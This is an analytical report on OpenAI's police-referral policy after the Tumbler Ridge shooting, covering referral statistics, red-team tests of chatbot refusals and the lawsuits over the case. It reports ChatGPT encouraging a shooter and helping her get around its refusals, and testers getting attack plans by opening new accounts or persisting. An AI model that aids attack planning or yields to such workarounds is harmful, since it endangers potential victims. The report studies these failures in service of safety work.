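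Looser referral criteria can't help with the 100 planners the software misses, because reviewers never see them. Those 100 make up more than two-thirds of the planners who still go unreported under the looser criteria.

The result depends heavily on the number of planners, which nobody knows. With the same software and the same reviewers, it changes like this:

| Planners among 1.2 billion users | Correct reports, strict | Correct reports, looser | Extra false reports per extra planner |
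| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6% | 1% | 356 |
| 1,000 | 38% | 12% | 36 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 59% | 4 |

If 10,000 users are planning attacks, the looser rule seems well worth its false alarms. If only 100 are, almost everyone OpenAI reports to the police under that rule is harmless. People who disagree about the threshold may just be assuming different numbers of attackers, and OpenAI could narrow the disagreement by asking the police what they found after each referral and publishing the results.

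Improving the software would help more than changing the reviewers. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the strict reviewers would report 120 harmless people instead of 1,200 and still report 720 planners. OpenAI hasn't published an error rate for its violence detection. According to Bot Mutiny, in October the company was still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably".

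Reading 120,900 flagged cases at ten minutes each would take reviewers about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly eleven people. At an hour each, it would take nearly 70 people. OpenAI's actual team is small, has millions of ChatGPT messages to go through and is already falling behind, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Reviewers in a hurry are likely to make both kinds of mistake more often, so hiring more of them could help OpenAI catch more planners without changing the threshold. It is one of the few measures that might satisfy both the staff who wanted more referrals and the lawyers who worried about privacy.

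### What attackers reveal beforehand

Attackers often reveal their plans to someone other than the target, which threat assessment specialists call "leakage". The Safe School Initiative, a 2002 study by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, examined 37 American school attacks and found that in about four out of five, at least one other person knew the attacker was thinking about it. That person was usually a friend, schoolmate or sibling. Few of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. A 2018 FBI study of 63 people, most of them adults, who had carried out various kinds of shootings found that a little over half had leaked their intentions.

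The Tumbler Ridge case fits this pattern if the allegations against Bryant are true. It also fits the finding about direct threats, since no public account describes Van Rootselaar warning the school. A reviewer who waited for an explicit threat against a named target would miss many attackers like this, so OpenAI had good reason to stop expecting one.

But these studies started with people who had attacked and looked back at what they had said, so they don't measure how often people who talk about violence go on to attack. In the worked example, leakage research is relevant to the 90% of planners whom the software catches. It doesn't help with the larger problem, which is the one in 10,000 harmless users whom the software flags by mistake.

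The research also suggests that 90% is too high. Software can't detect a plan that the user never types. If only half of the planners told ChatGPT anything revealing and the software caught 90% of those, it would find 450 of the 1,000. The strict reviewers would then report 360 planners and the same 1,200 harmless users, so fewer than a quarter of their reports would be correct.

It is hard to know whether people reveal violent plans to a chatbot as often as they do to friends. Someone who tells a friend may want attention, help with the plan or somebody to talk them out of it. ChatGPT is available at any hour and doesn't repeat conversations to classmates, so a lonely teenager might tell it more. But people also use it to write stories and test ideas, so the same words would be weaker evidence there than in a message to a friend.

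To settle this, researchers would have to take a large sample of users whom the software had flagged, including those whom reviewers dismissed, and find out later which of them had committed violence. Serious attacks are so rare that even 100,000 flagged users might include too few attackers to learn much from, so the researchers would probably have to count assaults, stalking and weapons charges as well. They would need police records about people who had done nothing wrong, which raises the same privacy problem as the referrals.

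### A referral that probably worked

The clearest public example of a useful referral is the case of a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. He began talking to ChatGPT in March 2026 about a girlfriend who had just left him, and soon threatened to kill her before the end of the month. According to 박 (2026) in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, he planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI.

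In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today. By then he was also threatening the woman's family. A deputy who read the messages thought they looked like rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. When officers went to check that she was safe, she told them he had kept calling and messaging her since the break-up. She had saved many screenshots.

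He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. Under the plea deal he got eight years of probation, with no prison sentence and no conviction on his record.

This case is persuasive because of the evidence outside ChatGPT. The police had a frightened woman and her screenshots, so they didn't have to guess from his chats whether he was only fantasising. His lawyer said he had never owned guns, and if that is true, he may have been further from murder than his messages suggested. But he was already harassing her, so it would be odd to call him harmless. The worked example sorts everyone into planners and harmless people, and he doesn't fit neatly into either.

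He had given a target, a means and a date, so he would probably have met OpenAI's older criteria too. The problem in this case was delay. If he made his first threat in March, as 박 reported, the date he had given passed at least a month before the sheriff's office received the messages. It is unclear how much of the delay was at OpenAI and how much at the FBI. A looser threshold would not have helped much, but faster reviews or a more direct route to the local police might have.

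The file that reached the sheriff's office contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer has complained of the same omission, so it may be OpenAI's usual practice. Leaving out the replies makes false alarms more likely, and it also means the police file won't include anything embarrassing that ChatGPT wrote.

### What a false report does to people

For a harmless user, the worst outcome of a referral is a police visit that goes wrong. Officers who expect an armed attacker may arrive with guns drawn at the home of someone who is frightened, drunk or mentally ill. Most visits probably end with an awkward conversation, but the more harmless people OpenAI reports, the more likely it is that one of these visits will end badly.

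How much this should count depends on how many attacks the visits prevent. Suppose that one in ten of the extra 135 planners reported by the looser reviewers would have attacked, and that a referral stops a quarter of those attacks. The looser rule would then prevent three or four attacks and produce about 1,400 extra false reports for each one. If one in a thousand of the resulting visits left somebody seriously hurt, that would be one or two people for each attack prevented, which most people would probably accept if the attack was like the one in Tumbler Ridge. If it were one visit in a hundred, about 14 people would be seriously hurt for each attack prevented, and the looser rule would be hard to defend. These rates are invented too, but the police could measure the real ones.

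False alarms can cause harm besides injury. Brazil's authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his eight-year-old son. That may have saved the boy's life if the farmer is guilty, but if his lawyer is right, he lost his freedom and contact with his son over things he typed to a chatbot.

Users of other companies' chatbots face this risk too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after she told Anthropic's chatbot Claude about her violent ideas. Someone charged with a felony can lose a job or a home even if a jury later acquits them. Cases like hers also make false positives harder to count, because prosecutors may charge a person for the words alone. The charge would then count as a success in the company's figures even if she had never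 intended to hurt anyone.

People may also stop confiding in ChatGPT if they think it could lead to a police visit. More than a million users a week talk to it about suicide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. Even if OpenAI doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, many of these users may also be angry at someone else, and a suicidal user can't easily tell which sentence could lead to a referral. If they say nothing, ChatGPT can't direct them to help, and OpenAI gets no warning of possible violence.

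Someone who confides a plan to kill other people seems to have a much weaker claim to secrecy than someone who is only in danger themselves. But that difference doesn't help with users who keep quiet because they misunderstand the rule. OpenAI could estimate how many there are by checking whether people wrote less about violent or suicidal thoughts in the weeks after August 2025, when many learned that it might report them. It could also explain the rule more clearly, with examples of what it does not report.

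Anthropic's referral slightly weakens another objection, that dangerous users would move to a chatbot that doesn't report them. They still could, since some models run on a person's own computer, where no company is watching. But many people who confide in a chatbot aren't thinking about detection. The Florida analyst, for example, typed his plan into an account that OpenAI could trace to him.

### Impostors, wrong addresses and bias

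Al-Sibai raised the problem of swatting, in which someone sends armed police to a victim's home by faking an emergency. An attacker could open a ChatGPT account in another person's name, write violent threats and wait for OpenAI to call the police. This would be slower and less reliable than a phone call, because the software would have to flag the messages and reviewers would have to decide to report them. But it could be worth the trouble, because police might take a warning from OpenAI more seriously than an anonymous call. Reviewers should be suspicious of a new account whose owner gives a full name and address alongside the threats. An account with years of ordinary use and a matching payment card is much harder to fake.

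She also asked how OpenAI finds out where users are. The company may have a name, an email address and payment details, but free users may have given it very little. If it guesses wrong, the police visit someone who never wrote the messages. OpenAI should therefore include in each referral how sure it is about the user's identity as well as about the threat.

She also asked whether having people judge the tone of messages undermines OpenAI's claims about what AI can do. That is a poor argument against human review, even if it might embarrass the company. In the worked example, strict reviewers remove 99% of the false flags, which cuts the number of harmless people reported to the police from 120,000 to 1,200.

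Bias is a more serious concern. Reviewers may misread slang, lyrics or dark humour from a culture they don't know, and those relying on a translation can easily miss a joke. People with psychosis may describe frightening acts they have no intention of carrying out. Some of the groups most likely to be flagged by mistake may also have the most to fear from the police, so the same mistake could harm them more.

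OpenAI could test for this by giving reviewers the same conversation with different names, dialects or diagnoses and seeing whether the decision changed. It could also compare how often referrals from different countries and languages turned out to be mistaken. Neither test requires publishing anybody's messages. But reporting nobody also has unequal effects, because some groups are more likely than others to be victims of unreported threats. The analyst's former girlfriend was so afraid of his reaction that she broke up with him by phone.

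### What the police can handle

The police would have little trouble handling the current number of referrals. Two hundred in three months is a little more than two a day, spread over several countries. Even the looser reviewers' 6,855 reports in the example would be about 19 a day worldwide. A bottleneck is more likely at the FBI, which passed on OpenAI's information in the Florida and Brazilian cases.

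The bigger danger is that officers stop taking the reports seriously. If 38% of OpenAI's referrals turn out to be correct, an officer has good reason to act on the next one. If only 12% are correct, and every other AI company is sending its own reports, a busy detachment might start putting them off. The looser rule could then help police reach fewer people planning attacks than the strict one. If the police acted promptly on 90% of the strict reviewers' reports but only 70% of the looser reviewers', they would reach 648 planners under the strict rule and about 599 under the looser one.

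OpenAI could reduce this risk by grading its referrals, so that police can tell a stated plan for tomorrow from a month of vague hostility. It could also send referrals to a specialised unit first. Child-abuse reports already go through an organisation that reviews them before the police do, and a similar body for threats could combine reports from several AI companies about the same person.

### Checking before visiting

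Before deciding whether to visit someone, police can check their own records for guns, violence or earlier calls to the same address. Suppose this check clears 90% of the harmless people and wrongly clears 10% of the planners. Police would then visit about 770 planners and 600 harmless people from the looser reviewers' 6,855 reports. Visiting everyone the strict reviewers report would reach fewer planners and more harmless people.

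A check would improve the strict rule too, leaving 648 planners and 120 harmless people. But with a check, moving from the strict rule to the looser one would add about four unnecessary visits for each extra planner, instead of 36. A looser threshold therefore makes much more sense where the police screen reports carefully than where they send a patrol car to every one.

It would have suited Van Rootselaar, whose file already included mental-health calls and a gun seizure. But the police would still receive private conversations from 6,000 harmless people, some of whom would never find out. Rules for deleting the records of people the police clear would help, especially if the police might otherwise use an old referral against someone years later.

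### Responses that don't involve the police

OpenAI can also respond in milder ways on much weaker evidence, because a mistake harms the user less. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT is supposed to become more careful with information that someone could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs. A harmless novelist who gets an unhelpful answer about rifles will be annoyed, but annoying 120,000 users is a much smaller problem than making 1,200 unnecessary police reports.

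Some of these measures don't require OpenAI to judge anybody's intentions. Constantin reported that ChatGPT will refuse to give teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems even if nothing suggests that they are violent. Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can get normal access back by proving their age, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken police visit.

Ending a chat or pausing an account does the user more harm, and alerting a parent does more still, because a teenager may have good reasons to hide their thoughts from a violent or unsympathetic family. OpenAI could use trained counsellors before it reaches that point. A counsellor who offered to talk to a worrying user might learn in ten minutes whether they had a gun and a plan or were just going through a bad week. The user might refuse or lie, and OpenAI would need enough counsellors in enough languages.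 But harmless people would get a chance to explain themselves before OpenAI reported them, which the current process doesn't appear to give them.

None of these measures can remove a gun from a house. They best suit the many users who worry a reviewer but don't seem likely to attack soon, and they become risky when OpenAI uses them to put off a difficult referral. Banning Van Rootselaar was a response of this kind. It took OpenAI little effort and did not alert anyone who could have checked the gun safe.

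## April to November 2026: what ChatGPT told the shooter, and tests of its refusals

A referral to police takes time, because software has to flag a conversation and people have to read it. ChatGPT can refuse to help plan an attack within seconds, before any reviewer has seen the conversation. If it keeps helping, the user may become more dangerous while the conversation waits for review or goes unread.

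Mother Jones obtained chat logs in which the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked ChatGPT a practical question about his gun, and got an answer, less than three minutes before the shooting began. No reviewer could have stepped in that quickly. OpenAI has said it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, found an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to police. It therefore knew of one suspected shooter among its users about two months before it decided not to report Van Rootselaar.

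Refusals also matter when staff know about a user and decide not to refer him to the police. The same article describes the case, first reported by The Wall Street Journal, of a Texas teenager who may have been planning to attack his school. He spent hours with ChatGPT on fantasies about shooting teachers and classmates. OpenAI's leaders chose not to contact the authorities, and the company doesn't know of any violence he has committed since. Even if that decision was right, ChatGPT could have stopped taking part in the fantasies, and a harmless teenager would have lost very little.

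OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about violence for purposes such as history or prevention. Refusing is a milder response than referring a user to police and needs less evidence, but a curt refusal can end a conversation that would have shown reviewers more, or send the user to another chatbot. It would be better for ChatGPT to withhold the dangerous details and keep the person talking.

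### The Mother Jones test

On 14 April 2026, Mark Follman of Mother Jones opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to prepare for a mass shooting. He used voice mode and began with ordinary questions about guns. ChatGPT answered those, but it resisted once he hinted at something other than normal practice and kept resisting when he pressed.

Follman then set up another account in about a minute and tried again. This time ChatGPT gave him extensive advice and a good deal of encouragement over about 20 minutes, even after he had mentioned earlier school massacres and said he would have to do the shooting soon. Later it began to refuse again, helped him once more, and then kept refusing.

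Follman never told ChatGPT outright that he planned to murder anyone. He argued that this made the test realistic, since many attackers hide their intent. He showed the whole conversation to a threat assessment specialist with decades of experience, who spoke anonymously and called the results "very disturbing". The specialist thought the safeguards were sporadic at best. He was also troubled that ChatGPT never asked what was wrong. Young attackers are often deeply unsure about killing people and about dying themselves, he said, so someone who shows concern and urges them to tell an adult may change their minds. ChatGPT's replies did not address that kind of doubt.

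The test showed that ChatGPT could fail badly in April 2026 on a free account, without the user needing any technical skill. It also showed that a refusal on one account did not protect against the same person using a new one. Van Rootselaar regained access after her ban by opening a new account.

Follman's test can't show how often ChatGPT fails. Even if his two conversations were a random sample, one failure in two would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. They weren't a random sample, because Follman has studied mass shootings for 14 years and chose his questions to match how attackers think. He may have been better than most teenagers at getting ChatGPT to fail, or more willing to keep pushing. His results from voice mode may not hold for typed conversations. The two accounts also received slightly different questions, so it is unclear whether the wording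 or chance explains the different results.

In his test, Follman had described a means and a rough time, though no target, so a real user who spoke this way might have met OpenAI's updated criteria for referring users to police. He asked OpenAI whether its software had flagged his account and what happened next. OpenAI declined to answer or to discuss ChatGPT's replies. A spokeswoman said the company had "already strengthened" its safeguards and had a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist violence.

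Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its commentary with some care. But it published long excerpts, and OpenAI did not tell the magazine they were inaccurate.

### Tests of several chatbots

Three larger projects help show whether Follman's results were typical. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots with CNN, as described in Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, announced a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests and released the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November 2026.

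| Test | Design | Systems tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH and CNN, November–December 2025 | Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios | 10 chatbots | Eight helped in more than half of their responses |
| Tech Against Terrorism, published July 2026 | Almost 2,500 single questions in English, with no follow-up | 27 models | 57% full refusals; about a third of responses gave usable help |
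| GAO, spring 2026 | Investigators covertly sought one attack plan from each platform | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | All four produced a feasible plan, each in under 12 hours |

The CCDH test is the closest to the Tumbler Ridge case because its scenarios included school shootings and the simulated users were teenagers. ChatGPT was one of the eight chatbots that usually helped. The two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

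Gizmodo cautioned that the findings looked limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are too few to rank chatbots with similar scores, but a gap as wide as the one between Claude and Perplexity is unlikely to be due to chance. It also weakens the excuse that no company could have done better, because one chatbot handled the same scenarios far more safely at the time. Companies can change their products quickly, though. The Irish Examiner reported in *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’: Chatbots helped researchers plot deadly attacks* that Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem.

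Tech Against Terrorism used a stricter definition of help, counting a response as usable only if it went beyond what a web search would easily turn up. In 15% of cases the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so judging responses by their opening sentences would have overestimated how safe the models were. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. For requests with identical technical content, compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the phrasing, which suggests that many models respond more to how a request sounds than to what the answer would let someone do.

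The 57% refusal rate is an average over 27 models and doesn't describe ChatGPT. It includes two open models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, and which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, the other 25 refused about 61% of the time. That is still a poor result for plainly harmful requests, and the organisation considers its test easy because it asked no follow-up questions.

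GAO's investigators had much more time. They consulted experts, chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. All four platforms produced feasible attack plans, including Claude, which had done best in the other two tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO's summary labels the results only by letter, so readers can't tell which plan came from ChatGPT. The companies generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

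These results are more consistent than they may seem, because the chance of at least one failure rises with every request. If a chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and each refusal is independent of the others, someone who makes ten requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. If it refuses 99%, the chance is about 10% for ten requests but 63% for a hundred. Real refusals aren't independent, since a chatbot that has just detected a threat should be more likely to refuse the next request. But if earlier warning signs don't affect later responses, refusals are nearly independent, and a determined person can keep asking for weeks.

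Tech Against Terrorism has counted over 30 publicly known incidents of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which someone got practical help from AI, and it links them to more than 70 deaths. Neither this count nor the evidence above measures how many attacks chatbots cause. Some of those attackers would surely have gone ahead without a chatbot.

### OpenAI's changes for long conversations

CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reported that OpenAI had earlier admitted its safeguards work more reliably in short conversations and may weaken in long or repeated ones. They may therefore be less reliable for a user who confides in ChatGPT every night for months.

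The day after O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. On 14 May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported results for a wider set of changes. The company had trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of what the user had said earlier. For example, a question about a building's opening hours is harmless by itself, but not when the user has spent the past hour describing their hatred of the people inside.

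The safety summaries extend this across separate conversations. When something seriously worrying comes up, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note, which ChatGPT can use later if it becomes relevant. ChatGPT might then decline to give details, try to calm the user or suggest something safer. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not a general memory of the user. Psychiatrists and psychologists, some with forensic experience, helped decide when the model should write a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

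To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote test conversations that imitate high-risk situations and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long conversation | Improved by 16% | Improved by 50% |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | Improved by 52% | Improved by 39% |

The improvements are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the success rates before or after the changes. A 52% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to about 30%, which would leave ChatGPT failing most of the time, or from 60% to about 91%.

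The figure does, however, limit how well ChatGPT could have been doing before. Because the new rate of safe responses can't exceed 100%, the old rate was at most about 66% if the 52% rise was relative, or 48% if OpenAI meant percentage points. Either way, ChatGPT had been giving unsafe responses in at least a third of the tests in which someone's danger to others became clear only across several conversations. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower. But a teenager who returns to thoughts of violence over several months is a difficult case of this kind.

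The improvement in cases of harm to others within one long conversation was much smaller, at 16%. Without the success rates, it is unclear whether ChatGPT was already fairly good at those cases or whether they are harder to fix.

OpenAI also had the notes scored in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. These mistakes matter little as long as the notes only shape ChatGPT's answers, but they would be more serious if reviewers relied on the notes to decide whether to call the police. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, which suggests that the extra caution does little to worsen replies for most people.

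OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, on conversations it designed, so the results need outside confirmation. Follman's test came a month earlier, so it can't show whether the changes worked. GAO ran its test in spring 2026 and may have finished before the changes took effect. Someone could repeat both tests fairly cheaply on the current version of ChatGPT.

OpenAI also did not say how long it keeps the notes, which matters in a case like Van Rootselaar's because she was allegedly planning for about three months. A new account would presumably start without any notes unless the company had recognised its owner.

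### What ChatGPT reportedly told Van Rootselaar

On 24 September 2026 Mother Jones published Follman's report on Van Rootselaar's two ChatGPT accounts. He told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of her chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter. He reported that ChatGPT encouraged her and helped her get past its own limits. It sometimes refused or pushed back, but she got around the refusals. The accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and violent images she had uploaded. She was still asking about school shootings on the day of the attack.

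If this is right, ChatGPT's failure to refuse would also have weakened detection and human review. Automated detection depends on what users type, so a chatbot that helps someone avoid its limits may also hide that person from the reviewers. The three safeguards would then have been less independent than people tend to assume.

According to the report, Van Rootselaar also told ChatGPT, in the new account, what had happened to the old one. OpenAI seems to have missed this chance to detect a banned user's return, which companies usually do by comparing names, devices or payment details. Many people mention a ban for harmless reasons, but far fewer also write at length about killing people. Software could look for that combination without having to judge whether anyone means it. It could also count how often a user's requests are refused over violence. OpenAI said in April that it was paying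 particular attention to people who repeatedly try to misuse its services, but it has not said whether repeated refusals send a case to a reviewer.

This evidence is stronger than hearsay, because Follman read portions of the chat history, but weaker than a public record. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) noted that Follman's article did not disclose its sources, so readers can't tell who supplied the material or whether that person had a reason to pick the worst parts. They also can't tell whether the terrible exchanges were a few among thousands of ordinary ones. That matters for judging ChatGPT's general behaviour, but much less for deciding whether it should ever have given those answers.

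Follman returned to the subject on 3 November in the Canadian news outlet The Tyee. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) again presented ChatGPT as having encouraged the shooter. Follman wrote both articles, so the later one isn't independent confirmation.

OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions about the chats. It had said earlier that it had strengthened its safeguards and would now refer the shooter's first account to police, but those statements don't address what ChatGPT told the shooter. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that Follman's reporting is accurate, because the company has the complete logs and could have pointed out an invented quotation. But it was also defending lawsuits over the shooting, and lawyers often advise clients who are being sued to say nothing, whether or not the allegations are true.

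Even complete logs would leave ChatGPT's influence on the attack uncertain. Van Rootselaar had been in psychiatric care, spent time on a forum for violent videos, and was allegedly getting money and advice from Bryant. ChatGPT's encouragement may have pushed her further, or she may have gone to it because she had already made up her mind. The case against ChatGPT would be much stronger if her plans became more definite after particular replies than if she arrived with a plan and asked for help. The logs that a California judge ordered released in December may help show which happened.

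## April to December 2026: the lawsuits and the dispute over the chat records

The chat logs are also central evidence in the lawsuits over the shooting. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports 41 suits against OpenAI and Altman by mid-November. Most were filed in three groups in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco.

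| Filed | Plaintiffs | Main claims against OpenAI and Altman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Families of seven people killed or injured (seven suits) | They failed to tell police about the shooter's conversations, and aided and abetted the attack |
| 2 September 2026 | People who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal (30 suits) | Similar claims, plus an allegation that public relations officials overrode the safety team |
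| 21 September 2026 | The government of British Columbia | Negligence, mainly for not telling police, and inadequate protections in ChatGPT |

These add up to 38, and the local school district brought one of the other three. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby, who was still premier, said the thirty September suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful. Mediation is normally confidential, so outsiders can't easily check his account.

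The plaintiffs want damages. British Columbia would spend any money it wins on supporting the town, including a new school to replace the one where the shooting took place, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The province may find it harder than the families to recover its costs, because California negligence law usually doesn't compensate a purely financial loss, meaning one without injury to the claimant's own body or property.

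### California or British Columbia

OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada. In September it filed dozens of motions arguing that the shooting involved British Columbia's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records were in the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). An American judge can dismiss a case if a foreign court is better placed to hear it, after weighing the witnesses' convenience and each place's interest in the dispute.

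Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, replied that OpenAI had made its decision in the United States. In a filing on 5 November, the individual plaintiffs added that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California. They also argued that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could leave some families with little more than funeral costs, McIntyre reported. Those rules mainly compensate relatives for lost financial support, which a 12-year-old does not provide. But American judges give this kind of argument limited weight unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it is hardly a remedy.

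Each side is right about where some of the evidence is. Most of the people who can explain why OpenAI didn't call the police are in California, while those who can explain what the police would have done are in British Columbia. Even if the cases stay in San Francisco, the judge could apply British Columbia's law to some of the questions.

### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

In American and Canadian law, people generally have no duty to control what a stranger does or to warn anyone the stranger might hurt. For example, someone who overhears a man in a bar planning a robbery doesn't break the law by staying silent. To sue successfully over a failure to act, a plaintiff usually has to show a special relationship, either between the defendant and the dangerous person (as between a prison and its prisoner) or between the defendant and the victim (as between a school and its pupil).

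The California Supreme Court applied this exception to therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist in 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her about two months later.

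The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The therapists had argued that they owed their patient confidentiality, but the court answered that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". It also found that the campus police, who had met Poddar and let him go, had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her.

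Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relied on the therapist rule in a filing on 29 October. According to McIntyre, he argued that OpenAI had a comparable duty because some people, including Van Rootselaar, used ChatGPT much as they would a therapist. OpenAI's lawyers replied in a motion on 18 November that neither ChatGPT nor the defendants are licensed psychotherapists under California law.

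Stacey's comparison has much to support it. Like a therapist who hears things a patient may tell no one else, OpenAI's reviewers had read messages that no police officer had seen. Van Rootselaar had also identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental-health problems, according to the judge's December ruling on the chat records. The plaintiffs' allegations about June 2025 also look rather like *Tarasoff*. According to McIntyre, they claim that two employees who reviewed the account found the danger of serious violence credible and advised the company to alert the authorities in Canada, but that others at the company overruled them. OpenAI disputes parts of that account.

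The ban is a poor defence against this comparison, even though OpenAI believed it had ended its relationship with the user eight months before the attack. If a duty arose when its staff read the messages, closing the account would not have fulfilled it, just as a therapist could not protect a patient's intended victim by cancelling the next appointment.

Still, a reviewer knows much less than a therapist, who meets the patient, can ask what they meant, and is trained in diagnosis. OpenAI's reviewers read the words of somebody they had never met and could not question, on a service that many people use to write fiction. In that respect they were closer to the campus police in *Tarasoff*, who dealt only briefly with a worrying man and had no continuing responsibility for him.

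OpenAI's point about licences is weaker than it looks. A 1985 California law (Civil Code section 43.92) protects psychotherapists from these suits unless a patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. That law limits a duty that the court created through its own reasoning about special relationships, which it has since applied to others, such as universities and their students. If OpenAI isn't a psychotherapist, it can't use the psychotherapists' protection. The judge would still have to decide whether to extend the duty to a new kind of relationship, and it would be odd to hold a chatbot company to a stricter standard than a psychiatrist.

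That makes the missing target a serious problem for the plaintiffs. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. He killed a boy within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, partly because a general warning to so many people would have done little good. No public account of the June 2025 messages mentions a particular victim or school. The plaintiffs could answer that one call to the police would have been more useful than a warning to a whole neighbourhood, because the police already had a file on the user and could have looked into her access to guns.

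Another policy objection to a duty that begins when staff read a conversation is that a company could avoid it by reading fewer conversations. A judge could instead hold companies responsible for what a careful company would have found, but that would push them to monitor everybody more closely and report many harmless people for fear of being sued. Therapists similarly argued in *Tarasoff* that they couldn't reliably predict violence. The court answered that it expected only reasonable care, not perfect predictions. That answer is less reassuring for a service with over a billion users, where even careful reviewers would make many mistakes.

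A different rule might help the plaintiffs without any comparison to therapy. Someone who volunteers to protect others has to do it carefully if doing it badly makes the danger worse or if people rely on it. The province's lawyers wrote that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" and "assumed the risk" when its managers decided not to tell the RCMP. But the people of Tumbler Ridge could hardly have relied on a review they had never heard of, so the plaintiffs would have to argue that the ban itself made the danger worse, for example because the shooter's second account had no history to worry a reviewer.

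If OpenAI did have a duty, a jury would also have to decide whether the company was careless. The plaintiffs may not be able to freely use O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today, even though it sounds damaging. American federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant improved its practices after the harm, since that would discourage companies from improving them. The rule covers only changes made after the injury, so the jury might hear about it if OpenAI loosened its referral criteria before the attack.

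### Whether a call would have prevented the attack

Under California civil law, the plaintiffs must also prove that OpenAI's silence was more likely than not a cause of the deaths and injuries. The rough calculation earlier in this account gave a referral a 24% chance of keeping guns from Van Rootselaar on one set of assumptions and 52% on another. A jury that accepted the lower figure should find for OpenAI on this point, even though a one-in-four chance of preventing a massacre is clearly enough reason to call the police, while a jury that accepted the higher figure could hold OpenAI responsible for the full harm. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery when a doctor is negligent, but California's courts have generally refused to.

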